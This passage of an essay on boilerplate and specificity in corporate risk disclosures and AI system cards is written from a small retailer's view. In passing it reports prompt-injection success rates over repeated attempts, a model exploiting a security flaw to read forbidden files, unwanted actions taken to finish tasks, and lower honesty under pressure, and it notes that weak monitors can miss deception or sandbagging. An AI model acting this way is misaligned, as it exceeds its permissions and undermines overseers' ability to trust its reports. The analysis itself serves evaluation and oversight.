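Covid-19 showed researchers unusually clearly how companies come to use the same words, because almost every company had to start writing about the same new danger within a few months. In *The Spread of COVID-19 Disclosures*, Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2020) searched the filings of 3,644 listed US companies from January to May 2020. Two early mentions reported something particular to the company. On 22 January Moderna wrote about developing a vaccine, and six days later Starbucks wrote about its operations in China. By the end of May, 99.6% of the companies had mentioned the disease or a related term, so a mention no longer helped to distinguish one company from another.

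*Covid-19 Risk Factors and Boilerplate Disclosure*, by the law professors Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard, examined the annual and quarterly reports of 3,000 companies from January 2020 to the end of 2023. The law firm Allen Matkins, in its post *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, quotes the paper's conclusion that companies engaged in "follow the leader" copying of the first Covid-19 disclosures and were then slow to change the text after the facts changed.

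Boilerplate is easier to write than company-specific disclosure. A lawyer drafting a Covid-19 risk factor in April 2020 could read dozens of published ones for free, all already approved by other companies' lawyers. To write something specific, the lawyer would have had to ask managers which factories might close and how long the cash would last. Keeping the text in later reports was also easier than changing it.

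Some of the similarity was justified, since the pandemic threatened most companies in similar ways at first. But that doesn't explain why the text was slow to change. By 2022, a cruise line and a software company faced very different problems from Covid-19, and both companies' problems had changed since 2020. Choi and colleagues concluded that companies tailor their disclosures only when doing so benefits them beyond meeting the SEC's general requirements.

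Companies may gain more than they realise by cutting boilerplate, because they are billed for legal work but not for money lost in the market. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) examined the documents companies use when they first sell shares to the public. Ten percent more boilerplate was associated with savings of about $65,000 in legal fees, but also with companies giving up as much as $5 million to $6 million in the market. Buyers who can't tell how risky a company is have reason to pay less for its shares. The estimate is a correlation, and companies that copy more may have other weaknesses that depress the price. But even if boilerplate caused only a tenth of the loss, it would cost several times what it saved.

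An AI developer has a weaker reason to avoid boilerplate, because small deployers can't easily penalize it for using boilerplate. The retailer doesn't bid for the model and can't respond to a vague card by offering a lower price. It can choose another model, but that doesn't help if the other cards are just as vague.

Disclosure rules can also spread boilerplate by requiring companies to publish a section on risk even if they have little to disclose. Dyer and colleagues compared the riskiest fifth of companies, measured by share volatility, with the safest fifth. The riskiest companies had already published a good deal about their risks before the SEC required it in 2005, and they added relatively little afterwards. The safest companies added a lot, and their text was more standardised, more repetitive, harder to read and less quantitative.

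Allmendinger and colleagues describe a weaker link between cybersecurity disclosures and breaches after the SEC's 2011 guidance, which fits the same pattern. Suppose, as a made-up example, that before the guidance 60% of companies with weak security disclosed the risk and 20% of those with strong security did. Finding a disclosure would triple the odds that a company's security was weak. If the guidance raised those figures to 95% and 90%, finding one would raise the odds by only about 6%.

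Companies' disclosures about AI may also be turning into boilerplate. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. For 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some of them may face real dangers from other people's AI, such as fraud or a better-equipped competitor, but others probably added a paragraph because other companies had.

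A keyword search can find sentences about AI, but it can't separate the specific ones from the generic ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked 385 of their matches by hand, and all but two referred to AI. But when they read 495 sentences about AI from the risk sections of 50 companies, they discarded 51 that were headings, vague remarks about using AI, or otherwise not about a risk. Many of the remaining sentences described risks only in generic terms.

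### Cards for open models

The same problem affects the best available survey of model cards, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The survey examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of 11 January 2026. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

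Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card of some kind and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for words from a list of risks by the US standards agency NIST. They found terms for information security in the cards of 288 models, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in those of 256, and for harmful bias in those of 183.

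These figures are an upper limit on how many cards contain useful safety information, and the true number may be far lower. The word "bias" appears in "We tested for bias in 14 languages and found the following", but also in "We have not tested for bias". A disclaimer that a model "may generate harmful content" would be true of all 500 models, but Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on such general disclaimers without describing the tests, the failures developers had seen, or the conditions under which the model became less safe.

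The amount of safety wording depended mostly on who had made the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained fewer. Chae and colleagues also converted each card's text into numbers that represent its meaning, then used software to group cards with similar meanings. Several developers' cards formed clusters of their own.

Some of this clustering is to be expected, because Qwen models alone made up 19.2% of the sample and a developer that releases one model in several sizes has little reason to write a new card for each. The clusters therefore don't prove that developers reuse safety wording for models that behave differently, though they suggest that a card's style reflects the developer's habits more than the model's risks.

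The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety keywords a card contained, so demand from users doesn't seem to have led to better cards. A small deployer that picks a popular model on the assumption that somebody must have asked for proper documentation is probably making a mistake. The keyword count has the same weakness here as before, since a short card with one good test would score below a long one full of disclaimers.

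Chae and colleagues identify another fault that no measure of boilerplate would pick up. Developers often train a model partly on the output of another model, which can pass on the other model's habits of refusing or complying, and the cards rarely disclose this in a consistent way. A card could be short, original and detailed throughout and still leave that out. (Chae and colleagues propose a template that asks for it.)

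### When a card is hundreds of pages long

Cards for open models are often thin, while system cards for the most capable closed models can run to hundreds of pages. That length raises the suspicion that they are filling with boilerplate, as risk factors did.

One way to check a model card for boilerplate is to replace the model's name with a competitor's and see which sentences become false. Test results usually become false, while a general warning about wrong answers stays true and could be cut without much harm. But a description of how the developer ran a test may also stay true, particularly if other developers use the same test, and readers need it to understand the result. A card could therefore have many pages that would fit any model and still contain little that a careful editor would remove.

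Text repeated from the previous card needs similar care. If the developer ran the same test on the new model, it should describe the test in the same words, because a new description would make readers wonder what had changed. A repeated result, such as "The agent did not reveal customers' addresses", is more worrying because it may mean either that the developer tested the new model and got the same answer or that the old sentence was left in place. An unchanged sentence in a company's annual report at least concerns the same company, but a new system card concerns a different model, so the repeated result is evidence about that model only if the developer has run the test again.

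A 300-page card could pass all these checks, with detailed results on every page. At 400 words a page, it would have 120,000 words, about three times as many as the median 10-K in Dyer and colleagues' sample, and would take eight hours to read at 250 words a minute. If two of the pages concerned agents that handle money, the retailer would need to read for only about three minutes, but might never find those pages. The useful part would be hard to find even though the card isn't boilerplate, and making the text more specific would only make that worse.

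Chae and colleagues argue that disclosure should work better for model cards than for privacy notices and other consumer documents, because the people who build on models are more sophisticated and technically capable. That may be true of a software company that adapts an open model, but not of a furniture retailer with thirty employees. Chae and colleagues also warn against filling a card with a long list of items, and this warning matters more for readers who can't tell which items are important.

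Cutting text helps only if the author cuts the right text, so adding a summary may be safer. The SEC hoped its 2020 rule change would lead to both shorter risk factors and summaries. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (2021) reviewed 439 companies in the S&P 500 and found that 79% had more pages of risk factors after the change. The average rose from about 12 pages to about 13, and was above 12.5 even without the summaries. New text about Covid-19 accounted for some of the growth. Page counts don't measure whether the summaries helped, however, because a reader who stops after a good two-page summary is unaffected by the length of the full section.

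### The case for shared wording

Critics of standardised wording tend to overlook its advantages. It is quick to read, since someone who has read one card in a common format can go straight to the numbers in the next. It also makes differences easier to see. If five developers report a refund test in the same words and one adds "with filters off", the addition stands out. If all five use their own words, the retailer has to work out whether they ran the same test. Dyer and colleagues leave open whether standardised or tailored text serves readers better, and suggest that boilerplate on some subjects might help unsophisticated investors without helping sophisticated ones.

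Tucker and colleagues make the strongest case for repetition, in a study of mutual funds. Changing a fund's description of its strategy takes effort and approval, as changing risk factors does, so funds tend to leave the text alone until it no longer fits. The 5% of filings whose descriptions had changed most in a year came from funds that also showed the largest shifts among shares, bonds, cash and other holdings, while funds that kept their wording kept their portfolios fairly stable. An adviser who reads only the changes would save a lot of time and miss less than they might expect.

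Funds from the same company also resembled each other in wording more than they resembled similar funds from other companies. Tucker and colleagues call this "house language" and regard it as efficient, because staff who know the phrases can review many documents quickly. Chae and colleagues saw a similar pattern in model cards but regarded it as fragmentation. House language helps someone comparing two Vanguard funds or two of Meta's models, but it makes comparison harder for the retailer, who is looking at models from different developers.

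The mutual fund evidence also depends on stability that AI models lack. An index fund can use the same description for years because its strategy stays the same. Funds that invest in cryptocurrency, where the risks and vocabulary are still changing, use less boilerplate, and AI agents are closer to those funds. Developers replace models often, so a passage that has stayed the same through several cards can't reassure the retailer the way an index fund's unchanged strategy reassures an investor.

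Some risks, however, are common to nearly all models. Any agent that reads customers' emails may come across hidden instructions in one of them, and developers gain nothing by each explaining this in an original way. The Allen Matkins post proposes a solution for risk factors that resembles the list Atkins has since suggested. The SEC would write standard risk factors for dangers such as competition and natural disasters, and companies would refer to the ones that applied. They could then add the facts that made a danger greater for them than for others, for example that the main factory stands on an active earthquake fault in a flood zone. An AI developer would likewise refer to a standard description of hidden instructions in emails and add its own test result.

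## Specificity in the report of a safety test

How much the furniture retailer learns from a developer's own test result depends largely on the result's specificity, which is the amount of checkable detail (names, numbers, dates, conditions) it gives about a risk. "Customers may trick the agent into paying refunds" and "customers tricked the agent in 12 of 1,000 attempts" describe the same risk, but a reader could prove only the second false.

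### Counting names, amounts and dates

Hope, Hu and Lu devised a way to measure specificity by computer in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*. They used software to search the risk factors in 14,865 annual reports, filed from 2006 to 2011, for seven kinds of phrase: percentages, amounts of money, times, dates, and the names of people, places and organisations. They then divided the number of these phrases by the number of words in the risk-factor section, leaving out very common words such as "the" and "of".

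Take two invented sentences about the same risk:

- "One supplier makes most of our motors, and its main factory has closed."
- "Acme supplied 60% of our motors in 2025, and its Ohio factory closed in May."

The first contains none of the seven kinds of phrase, so it scores zero. The second contains five (Acme, 60%, 2025, Ohio and May). Removing common words leaves nine of its 15 words, so it scores 5/9, or 56%. Real risk sections are mostly ordinary prose and averaged about 5%. Their length also grew faster than their detail. The average section grew from 4,193 words in 2006 to 6,051 in 2011, while its score fell from 5.6% to 5.2%.

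To check the measure, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate 95 of the risk sections from 1 to 5 on how far the text could apply to other companies. The 94 ratings they received had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores. That is decent agreement, but the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The instructions may have raised the correlation, because they illustrated the scale with sentences about Google that became more "specific" as they gained names and a percentage, which the software counts.

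Examples from Hope and colleagues show what the measure detects. Williams Controls, a maker of vehicle parts, scored high in 2007. It named its five main customers and gave each one's share of sales over three years, with Volvo at 17% in the latest year. Tennant scored low in 2010. It warned that it bought some components from a single supplier but named neither the components nor the supplier.

But Williams Controls also named a federal vehicle safety law of 1966 and the agency that enforces it. Those names probably raised its score too, although any other maker of vehicle parts could have printed the same sentence. An invented line from a model card is a more extreme example: "On 4 May 2026, Maria Lopez of our Dublin office opened a $2 million safety laboratory in Boston with Acme." It has six of the counted phrases and 14 words once common words are removed, so it scores 43%. The retailer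 would learn nothing from it about how the model behaves.

A useful sentence can just as easily score too low. "The agent refunds anyone who claims to be the shop's manager" scores zero, though the retailer would want to read it more than almost anything else in the card. "Customers tricked the agent in 12 of 1,000 attempts" also scores zero, because plain counts aren't among the seven kinds of phrase. Changing it to "1.2% of attempts" would raise the score but remove the number of attempts, which the reader needs.

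The measure is good enough for comparing thousands of reports by companies that didn't know about it, but it would be a bad target for AI developers, who could score well on it by adding dates and office addresses.

### What investors and analysts did with the detail

Specific information can be good or bad news, so Hope and colleagues measured the size of the abnormal return in the three days around the filing, ignoring its direction. The average was about 4%. The reaction was about 0.08 percentage points larger for companies whose specificity was one standard deviation higher, after controls for the length and readability of the report, the number of risk words, company size, earlier earnings news and other factors. Trading volume was about 2% higher, though the evidence was weaker. Amounts of money and dates contributed most, while names of people, places and organisations had no clear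 effect by themselves.

An effect of 0.08 points is small, but a 10-K contains much besides the risk factors. More seriously, companies with specific risk factors may differ from others in some lasting way, such as having more attentive shareholders. Hope and colleagues therefore ran a placebo test, in which they assigned each company's 2006 specificity score to its annual reports from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the risk factor section. If the score merely reflected a lasting trait, it should also have predicted the reactions to those earlier reports.

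The placebo test found no significant effect, which is somewhat reassuring. However, it had only 4,158 observations, and its margin of error includes both zero and an effect as large as the one in the main test. So the placebo result is what one would expect if specificity mattered, but it isn't strong evidence against the alternative.

The last test used share valuations by analysts at Morgan Stanley, which since 2007 has required them to give three for each share: a base case, an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case. An analyst who understands a company's risks should set the bull and bear cases further apart when the price is likely to end up further from the base case. Hope and colleagues collected 627 sets of valuations for companies whose risk disclosures were in the most specific and least specific fifths.

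For companies with specific risk factors, the analysts' gaps predicted how far the price would end up from the base case. When the gap was wider by 10% of the base value, the price ended up about 1.6 percentage points further from the base case. For companies with vague risk factors, the difference was about 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps were also slightly narrower where risk factors were specific.

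This is closer to the retailer's problem than a price reaction is. To set a refund limit, the retailer needs to estimate how often the agent will fail and have some idea of how wrong that estimate could be. The evidence comes from one bank's professional analysts, though, and some businesses may be easier both to describe and to value.

### The elements of a specific test result

In one item of its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". OpenAI names an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the comparison and explains that the test requests came from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. But the item gives no failure rates, so a reader can't tell whether failures fell from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. It refers readers to the full system card for more detail.

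An invented result for the retailer's kind of agent might read:

"We tested the version released on 2 March, with the filters customers receive, in 200 conversations in which a simulated customer asked for a refund that the shop's policy ruled out. The agent paid the refund at the first request in 4 conversations (2%; 95% interval 0.8% to 5.0%) and within ten requests in 14 (7%; 4.2% to 11.4%). We counted a refund only if the order system recorded a payment. In most of the conversations where the agent paid, the simulated customer claimed to work for the shop."

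In under 90 words, this contains eight things that a specific result needs:

- the behaviour tested, which is paying the refund and not merely promising it
- the model version
- the safeguards, which were on and were the ones customers get
- the number of cases (200 conversations)
- the number of attempts per case (up to ten)
- who or what judged success (the order system's records)
- the uncertainty, given as a range around each rate
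- the known failures (customers who claimed to work for the shop)

Leaving out any of these details can lead readers to misinterpret the result. If the developer had switched the filters off, the retailer's own agent might do better than 2%. If another AI model had judged success by reading the conversations, it might have counted polite promises as payments.

Most items on this list have a counterpart in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 questions about what a report contains cover the threat that the test relates to, how evaluators built and graded the test, how they got the model to perform at its best, the results, how people did on the same test, and how the developer interpreted the findings. A report earns one point for each full answer and half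 a point for each partial one.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to stop developers from earning points with empty text. They asked for details such as the experience of the people who wrote the questions, rather than whether a report "describes how the test was developed", which almost any sentence would satisfy. They also want the report to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability was present or absent, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. If an AI model did the grading, the report should identify it and state how closely it agreed with human graders, because automated graders can recognise answers from models of their own family and score them too highly.

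The standard grades only the report. A developer could earn every point for a poor test of a dangerous model if it described the test fully enough for experts to see the problem. The retailer has no experts, so a complete report protects it only if the result is also easy to understand or someone else checks the test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard and were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met in part or in full by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. For instance, none included an example test question or the full details of how the evaluators had prompted the model. For its best-documented test,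 the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 applicable criteria in part or in full.

One of their examples shows how much a missing condition can matter. The o3 report included a multiple-choice test on solving problems in virology experiments, with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to find all the correct answers. o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but few readers could have guessed that the format affected the conclusion.

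STREAM covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological dangers, although McCaslin and colleagues expect it to extend fairly easily to other dangers. Broader guidance followed in early 2026, when NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) then built on that draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the EU, Japan and the US. The document leaves out tests of safeguards, of agents, and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't cover a refund test, which is all three.

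*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from the Canadian government department ISED, is the guidance closest to the retailer's needs. It applies to evaluations of any kind and recommends reporting the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, and the uncertainty. It also recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, which the eight elements above cover only partly. When a developer tests its own model, the reader should know that the developer chose the cases and decided which results to publish.

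### Zero failures and repeated attempts

Suppose a developer reports that an agent faced 300 attempted refund frauds and paid none of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the agent fails with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 attempts without a failure about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At a rate of 0.5%, it would do so about 22% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, zero failures in 300 attempts therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit, which is 10% for 30 failure-free attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. If 2,000 customers a year tried to get refunds they weren't owed, a 1% failure rate would mean about 20 improper refunds a year.

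Six days after OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution is correct, but it is equally true of every other model. Giving the number of cases tested beside each result with no failures would let readers judge how much that result should reassure them.

Repetition creates the opposite problem, because a rate that looks low for one attempt can become high for a persistent customer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

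1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. A human shop assistant would probably stop listening well before the hundredth attempt, but the agent may treat each new conversation as the first.

The formula fails when attempts aren't independent. Suppose one trick in a hundred always works on the agent and the other 99 never do. A customer who picks a trick at random has a 1% chance of success. Repeating that trick a hundred times leaves the chance at 1%, while trying all hundred tricks in turn guarantees success. The formula gives 63% in both cases because the rate per attempt is the same. Attackers who learn from each refusal can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, and once a working trick appears on a web forum, the retailer may face it from hundreds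 of customers at once.

In real tests, repeated attempts are far from independent. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt and nearly 100% long before the 200th. Some of the attacks probably worked easily while others hardly ever did. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

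Developers should therefore measure the rate for repeated attempts directly and not leave readers to calculate it. In the invented refund result above, the formula would have given 18% for ten requests, based on 2% for one, but the measured rate was 7%. In other cases, the formula could give a rate that is too low.

The same card gave a success rate of zero across 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If those 200 attempts were the whole test, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. The result is much stronger if the developer made 200 attempts on each of many different cases, so a report needs to give both the number of cases and the number of attempts on each.

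### The elements applied to a real passage

An Anthropic system card covering its Mythos 5.1 model summarises some unwanted actions the model took to finish users' tasks. These occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", where a completion is one response from the model. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than the model could), overtly malicious actions, or long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. The table compares this passage and the sentences around it with the eight elements.

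| Element | What the passage gives | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Unwanted actions taken to finish a task, plus several kinds not found | A separate rate for each kind of action |
| Model version | Mythos 5.1 | Whether the model changed during the monitoring |
| Safeguards | Nothing definite | Whether filters were on |
| Number of cases | A rate without a total | The number of completions monitored |
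| Attempts per case | Nothing, since this is monitoring and not a test | The number of completions in a typical task |
| Judge of success | Anthropic's own monitoring | The share of bad actions that the monitoring catches |
| Uncertainty | An upper limit ("fewer than") | Whether the limit allows for missed cases |
| Known failures | Reading files outside a closed test environment; less honesty under pressure | How often each happens |

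A long card has room for details outside this summary, but a small deployer may read only the summary. It is much more specific than a general warning, and it admits faults. For example, an outside partner saw the model exploit a security flaw to access files it wasn't supposed to read, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

The rate is hard for the retailer to use because it is measured per completion, and the retailer cares about whole conversations. A rate of 0.01% would mean 100 bad completions in a million. If handling a refund took 50 completions and each had an independent 0.01% chance of including an unwanted action, about 0.5% of refunds would be affected. The true figure could be lower if bad completions tend to occur together in the same task. It could be higher if the monitor misses some bad completions, since a monitor that catches only half of them would halve the reported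 rate.

The same goes for the kinds of behaviour that the monitoring didn't find. Zero cases in a million completions would be excellent news if the monitor reliably detected deception, but a monitor that never detected it would also report zero. The rule about dividing three by the number of attempts assumes that the tester notices every failure.

Mythos 5.1 is more inclined than recent Claude models to go along with a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) that asks it to assert things it knows to be false. This is the detail most likely to matter to the retailer, but it is reported without a number. The retailer writes the system prompt, and if that prompt contained an out-of-date returns policy, an agent with this weakness might be less likely to object. A rate for this behavior, under stated conditions, would probably be more useful to the retailer than the 0.01%.

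### What specificity costs

Developers have reasons to be vague. Precise claims can expose them to lawsuits, reveal secrets, help attackers, mislead readers or go out of date.

Hope and colleagues found some evidence that the wish to keep secrets makes companies vaguer. They used research and development (R&D) spending as a stand-in for how much a company would lose by revealing its plans, and found that companies that spent more wrote slightly less specific risk factors. Other things equal, a company that spent 10% of its assets on R&D scored about 0.12 percentage points lower for specificity than one that spent nothing, against an average of 5.4%.

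The results for market reaction are more discouraging. Specific risk factors went with larger price reactions only among companies with no R&D spending. They seemed to make no difference among companies with R&D spending, a group that would include every AI developer. Perhaps companies with secrets give details about minor matters and leave out the details investors want. The result is tentative, because the difference between the two groups' price reactions was not statistically significant, although the difference in trading volume was.

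A developer has a weaker case for withholding safety test results than for withholding product plans. A 2% success rate for refund fraud doesn't reveal how the developer trained the model. A competitor who wants the figure can rent the model and run its own test, but the retailer can't. The rate may embarrass the developer, but that doesn't make it a trade secret. The developer has a stronger case for withholding prompts, training methods and the design of a filter, and the retailer has little use for them.

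Attackers are a more serious concern, since they could use a full account of a successful trick to repeat it. ISED advises evaluators to withhold methods of attack from the public, along with dangerous data and test questions that could end up in a later model's training. It suggests giving the public a general description and sending the details to the developer or to government institutes. Under STREAM, a developer can likewise leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report.

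So a card can give the rates and conditions but withhold the methods. The retailer needs to know that filters were on and that 14 of 200 simulated customers succeeded within ten requests, but not the exact words they used. The list of known failures is the hardest item. "Customers who claimed to work for the shop" gives a dishonest customer a hint, but it also lets the retailer add a rule that no one can get a refund by claiming to be staff. Telling only deployers wouldn't solve this, because thousands of small businesses won't keep a secret for long. A general description seems worth the risk if deployers can guard against the weakness. If only the developer can fix it, there is a good case for fixing it before disclosing it.

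Exact figures can also suggest more knowledge than the developer has. "The agent resisted 99.67% of attacks" sounds like the result of a very large test, but it could mean 299 of 300, in which case the true rate could plausibly be as low as 98.1%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting test results can hide assumptions, mix up different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. A model that answers 87 of 100 questions correctly may be no better than one that answers 83, for which ISED gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

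A developer can address this by reporting the raw counts, rounding the percentage and giving the interval, rather than by writing "highly resistant", which may rest on even fewer cases. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were tested, so it would be too narrow if real customers behaved differently from the simulated ones.

Finally, specific results can go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later. One correction changed the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on a benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort". A vaguer card that left out the setting would not have needed this correction. New versions of a model are a bigger problem, because they can make even a correct result obsolete.

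An old result can still be useful if the reader can tell that it is old. For that, the report has to give a date and model version beside each figure and include a change log that separates corrected typos from corrected results. When a new version comes out, the developer can mark each test as repeated or not repeated. If the refund test was not repeated, the retailer can keep its old refund limit but have a person approve payments until a new result appears.

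## Relevance to the deployer's own system and risks

A test result can include every detail an expert would ask for and still describe a risk the furniture retailer doesn't face. Different readers would want to know different things about a hypothetical developer. An investor would want to know that a single customer accounts for 40% of the developer's revenue. A regulator worried about catastrophe would want to know that its new model gives much better help with dangerous viruses than the last one. The retailer would want to know that agents built on the model reveal one customer's address to another in one of every 500 conversations.

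A fact is material if it would matter to the decision of a reasonable reader of a given kind, so a discloser has to choose the reader before judging what is material. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, make that choice the starting point for AI disclosure. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the nonprofit. They argue that investors need to know about a company's finances, governments about effects on society, campaigners about effects on people, and researchers about whatever bears on AI safety. One report can't satisfy them all, partly because some readers want to know about a model, some about a whole system, and some about the company.

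Allison-Hope and Wallace mention deployers only briefly, as an audience with needs of its own. Much of their work concerns investors, which may explain why they think high-level information, such as a company's strategy and who on the board answers for risk, is more likely to be material than details of its programmes. For the retailer, nearly the reverse is true, because it can't use the name of a board committee to set a refund limit.

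### A regime built for investors

Disclosures under securities law have long been written for investors. Allmendinger and colleagues call its test for what companies must disclose financial materiality. They contrast it with impact materiality, which also includes harm to other people, even if that harm never costs the company anything. Defenders of financial materiality argue that serious harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. If so, filings should end up covering that harm anyway.

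To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI involved. Half of the 1,901 incidents they could compare with filings were of a type the filings had never disclosed. Filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures (malfunctions, errors and successful attacks on an AI system), but only 2% of social harms (damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power). For instance, before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Alphabet had warned of that type of harm, but it had published no matching warning before changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

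Slow disclosure doesn't seem to explain the gap between system failures and social harms. Companies had not disclosed the risk type beforehand for 61% of system failures in 2016–2019, but this fell to 19% in 2024–2026 as they wrote more about AI. For social harms, the share barely fell, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. The gap also appeared within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms.

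Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. Consistent with this, the filings named only the company as the victim in 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety failures and limitations.

The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the study sorted harms. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms missing from filings fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to public information. The gap between system failures and social harms also shrank, but it remained. Allmendinger and colleagues searched only for passages that mention AI, so a social media company's general warning about misinformation might not count. The sample also leaves out private developers, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than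 any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

More fundamentally, matching by risk type can't prove that a company hid a risk or that its disclosure was useful. An incident may have no match because the harm cost the company nothing, or too little to matter to investors in a company of that size. Even when there is a match, the disclosure may not help a deployer. In April 2026 hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take the accounts over. Meta's annual report from January had mentioned "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", so the incident counts as disclosed. Meta's assistant is similar to the agent that the retailer wants to build, but the retailer couldn't have learned from that phrase how easily such an agent can be manipulated or which of its powers to remove.

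AI safety disclosure could develop a similar gap even if no developer acts in bad faith. The state transparency laws focus on catastrophes, so a developer could obey them all without publishing anything about refunds. The developer's financial interest is also unlikely to fill the gap, because a few leaked addresses at a thirty-person retailer would not noticeably affect the developer's accounts.

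### Who can act on what a system card contains

One way to judge a card's relevance is to ask who could act on each finding. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm from its capabilities, and system cards usually report on both. A test of weapons-related abilities shows what somebody could get out of the model. A government or the developer can respond to a worrying result, but the furniture retailer can do very little, because anyone who wants that kind of help can go to the model directly. The retailer has much more control over how the model tends to behave with its customers, both ordinary and dishonest.

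| Finding | Who can act on it | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Developer, governments | Restrict the release or require safeguards |
| Invented facts | Deployer | Have the agent quote the returns policy from a file |
| Instructions planted in emails | Deployer, developer | Keep an agent that reads emails from making payments |
| Leaks of personal data | Deployer, developer | Show the agent only the order under discussion |
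| Actions beyond what was authorised | Deployer, developer | Enforce the refund limit in the payment system |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) contains results useful to different readers. Suppose the retailer wants to let customers generate pictures of a sofa in their own living room. OpenAI tested two versions of its image model, with safeguards, on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Such images got through on 1.09% of prompts with one version and 1.41% with the other. The card also gives rates by policy area, including 0.52% and 1.04% for sexual images. These rates could help the retailer decide whether an employee should check pictures before they appear on its website. The retailer doesn't need to change anything in response to OpenAI's finding that neither version reaches its "High" threshold for biological or cyber abilities. The card has no results on whether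 the sofa is shown at the right size, although getting the size wrong is probably the mistake that would cost a furniture shop the most.

The summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card contains more that is relevant to a business that deploys agents. The model's unwanted actions give the retailer a reason to enforce its refund limit outside the model. The findings on sandbagging and evasion of oversight matter mostly to Anthropic, outside researchers and governments, because the retailer cannot investigate either.

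*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, describes limitations and known biases as perhaps the most actionable part of a system card for organisations adopting a system. A deployer that knows about a weakness can add a filter or have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. But this works only if the deployer has some control over the consequences. The retailer can guard against invented facts about its returns policy because it sets the policy and can check answers against it. Errors would be much harder to guard against if the agent advised customers on the fire safety of their homes.

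### Why a precise result may not transfer

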